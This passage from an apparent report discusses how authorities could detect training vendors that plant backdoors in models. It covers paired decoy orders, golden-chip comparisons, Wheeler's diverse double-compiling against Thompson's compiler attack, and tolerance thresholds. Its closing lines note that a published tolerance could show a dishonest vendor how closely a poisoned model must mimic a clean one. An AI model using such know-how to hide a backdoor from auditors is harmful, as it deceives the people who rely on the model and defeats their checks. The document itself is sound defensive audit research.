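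An authority could adapt the paired test to training by placing two orders with the same vendor, using the same recipe and similar data. One order would appear to come from a maker of door locks, whose models are worth attacking, and the other from a student with no product to sell. The authority would then measure each model's distance from its clean reference models. If the vendor treats the two customers alike, either model is equally likely to have the greater distance.

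One pair would prove little because honest models differ anyway. If the lock maker's model had the higher score in all five of five pairs, the chance of that happening by luck would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent.

With four pairs, the risk of a false alarm would be 1/16, or about 6 percent, so an authority that accepts a 5 percent risk needs at least five pairs, or ten orders. To keep the comparison fair, the authority should toss a coin to decide which customer sends which selection of data.

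A mistake in the reference pool matters less in a paired test. If the authority misunderstood how the vendor prepares images, both models would probably be too far from the pool by similar amounts, so the difference between them would still be informative. A paired test could also help with language models whose base model the vendor keeps secret, since the authority could compare the two deliveries directly.

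Paired orders will not expose a vendor that poisons every job, since both models would contain a backdoor. The ordinary threshold test is better for detecting such a vendor. Paired orders also need two covers that differ in how attractive they are to an attacker but not in anything that could change honest training. For example, a vendor might reasonably run a student's order on older machines, and the authority could mistake the effect for selective poisoning.

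### Reference chips and rebuilt compilers

Chip designers face much the same problem as customers of a training vendor. Many companies design a chip and pay a separate factory to make it, and the factory could add a hidden circuit that ordinary tests never activate. Investigators can look for such a circuit by comparing the delivered chips with reference chips, often called golden chips, that they have confirmed to be clean.

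Investigators can measure how much power a few chips use during set tasks, then take those chips apart layer by layer, which destroys them, to check whether the circuits match the design. If the circuits match, the investigators can measure the remaining chips without damaging them and look for any whose power use differs from that of the first few.

Comparing a circuit with its design can be nearly exact, because the design specifies what should be where. Comparing power use is less precise, because tiny manufacturing variations make even untampered chips differ, and a small hidden circuit that stays switched off may change power use by less than that. The power comparison closely resembles the Szeged audit, with its clean reference models, ordinary variation and a threshold. A model audit has no equivalent of the design comparison, because an authority can open a file of weights but no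 design specifies what each weight should be.

Software offers the clearest example of exact comparison. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs. It could also insert the tampering into every new version of itself, even when its own source code was clean, so reading that code would not reveal the tampering.

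David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling detects this with the help of a second compiler. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler A, and let T be an independent compiler. Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from s. The tester calculates

X = T(s), then Y = X(s),

and compares Y with A.

X and A will normally contain different instructions, because T translates source code in its own way. But if T works correctly, X does what s specifies, and so does A if it is honest. X and A must therefore produce the same output from the same source code, so X(s) = A(s). An honest compiler built from its own source code also reproduces itself exactly, so A(s) = A. Y and A should then be identical to the last bit. If A contains Thompson's tampering and T lacks the same tampering, Y and A will differ.

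This requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, without adding the time of day or anything random. The tester also has to recreate the settings used for the original, because an innocent difference can cause a mismatch. T only has to translate s correctly and not share the tampering, so it can be slow and not entirely trustworthy.

The method works because the second compilation removes the differences that the first one introduced. Training instead amplifies small rounding differences from step to step. An honestly followed training recipe can also produce a different model for each random seed, whereas a compiler's source code specifies exactly what the compiler should do with every valid program.

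An authority can get an exact match by rerunning recorded training steps on matching hardware and software, but this gives up the independence that makes Wheeler's method attractive. If the tampering were in the shared software, the rerun would reproduce it and the results would match. Rerunning on different hardware with independently written software would protect against that, but the results would no longer match exactly.

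### Dormant faults and the allowed difference

Most of the faults in these cases showed up directly once someone made the right comparison. A wrong lead result differs from the target, and a certificate for an imaginary product should not exist. A backdoor, however, may do nothing throughout the audit, so the authority has to rely on the backdoor's side effects. The closest parallel is hidden circuits in chips, where investigators also rely on side effects unless they take the chip apart.

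*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares a proficiency test to calibrating an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing rules out any claim to accuracy. A test purchase provides weaker evidence whether the model passes or fails, because a model that passes may contain a dormant backdoor and one that fails may only be undertrained.

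The other difference is that nobody has agreed how much two honestly trained models may differ.

| Test | What the tester compares the result with | Difference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in blood | Target concentration | 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent, whichever is greater |
| Alcohol in blood, Houston | Concentration stated by the supplier | The measurement's uncertainty |
| Lead in dust and paint | Results from a declared round | A range calculated from those results |
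| Rebuilt compiler | The suspect compiler | None |
| Trained model | The authority's clean reference models | A threshold the authority sets for one order |

A blood laboratory can look up its limit in advance and check its own work against it, but a vendor learns its limit only after the authority accuses it.

The allowed difference also depends on what the authority measures. Berta and colleagues considered IPGuard, which identifies stolen models by the labels they give to images near the boundary between two classes. They rejected it because its developers had found that new starting weights alone change these boundaries greatly, so two honest models would look unrelated. The allowed difference would then have to be so wide that many poisoned models might pass. Dataset Inference, another method for detecting theft, can instead mistake an independently trained model for a copy if both learned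 from similar data. A poisoned model might therefore look too much like a clean one for any limit to separate them.

Vendors and regulators could try to agree on a tolerance by experiment. A standards body might ask a dozen companies to train the same model several times on their usual equipment, then publish how far apart the results were. EPA's experience suggests that some of these runs should be blind, because companies that knew about the trial would probably take more care than usual. The published figure would apply only to that task and measure, but a court could compare it with the authority's own pool. A dishonest vendor could also learn from it how closely a poisoned model had to resemble a clean one.
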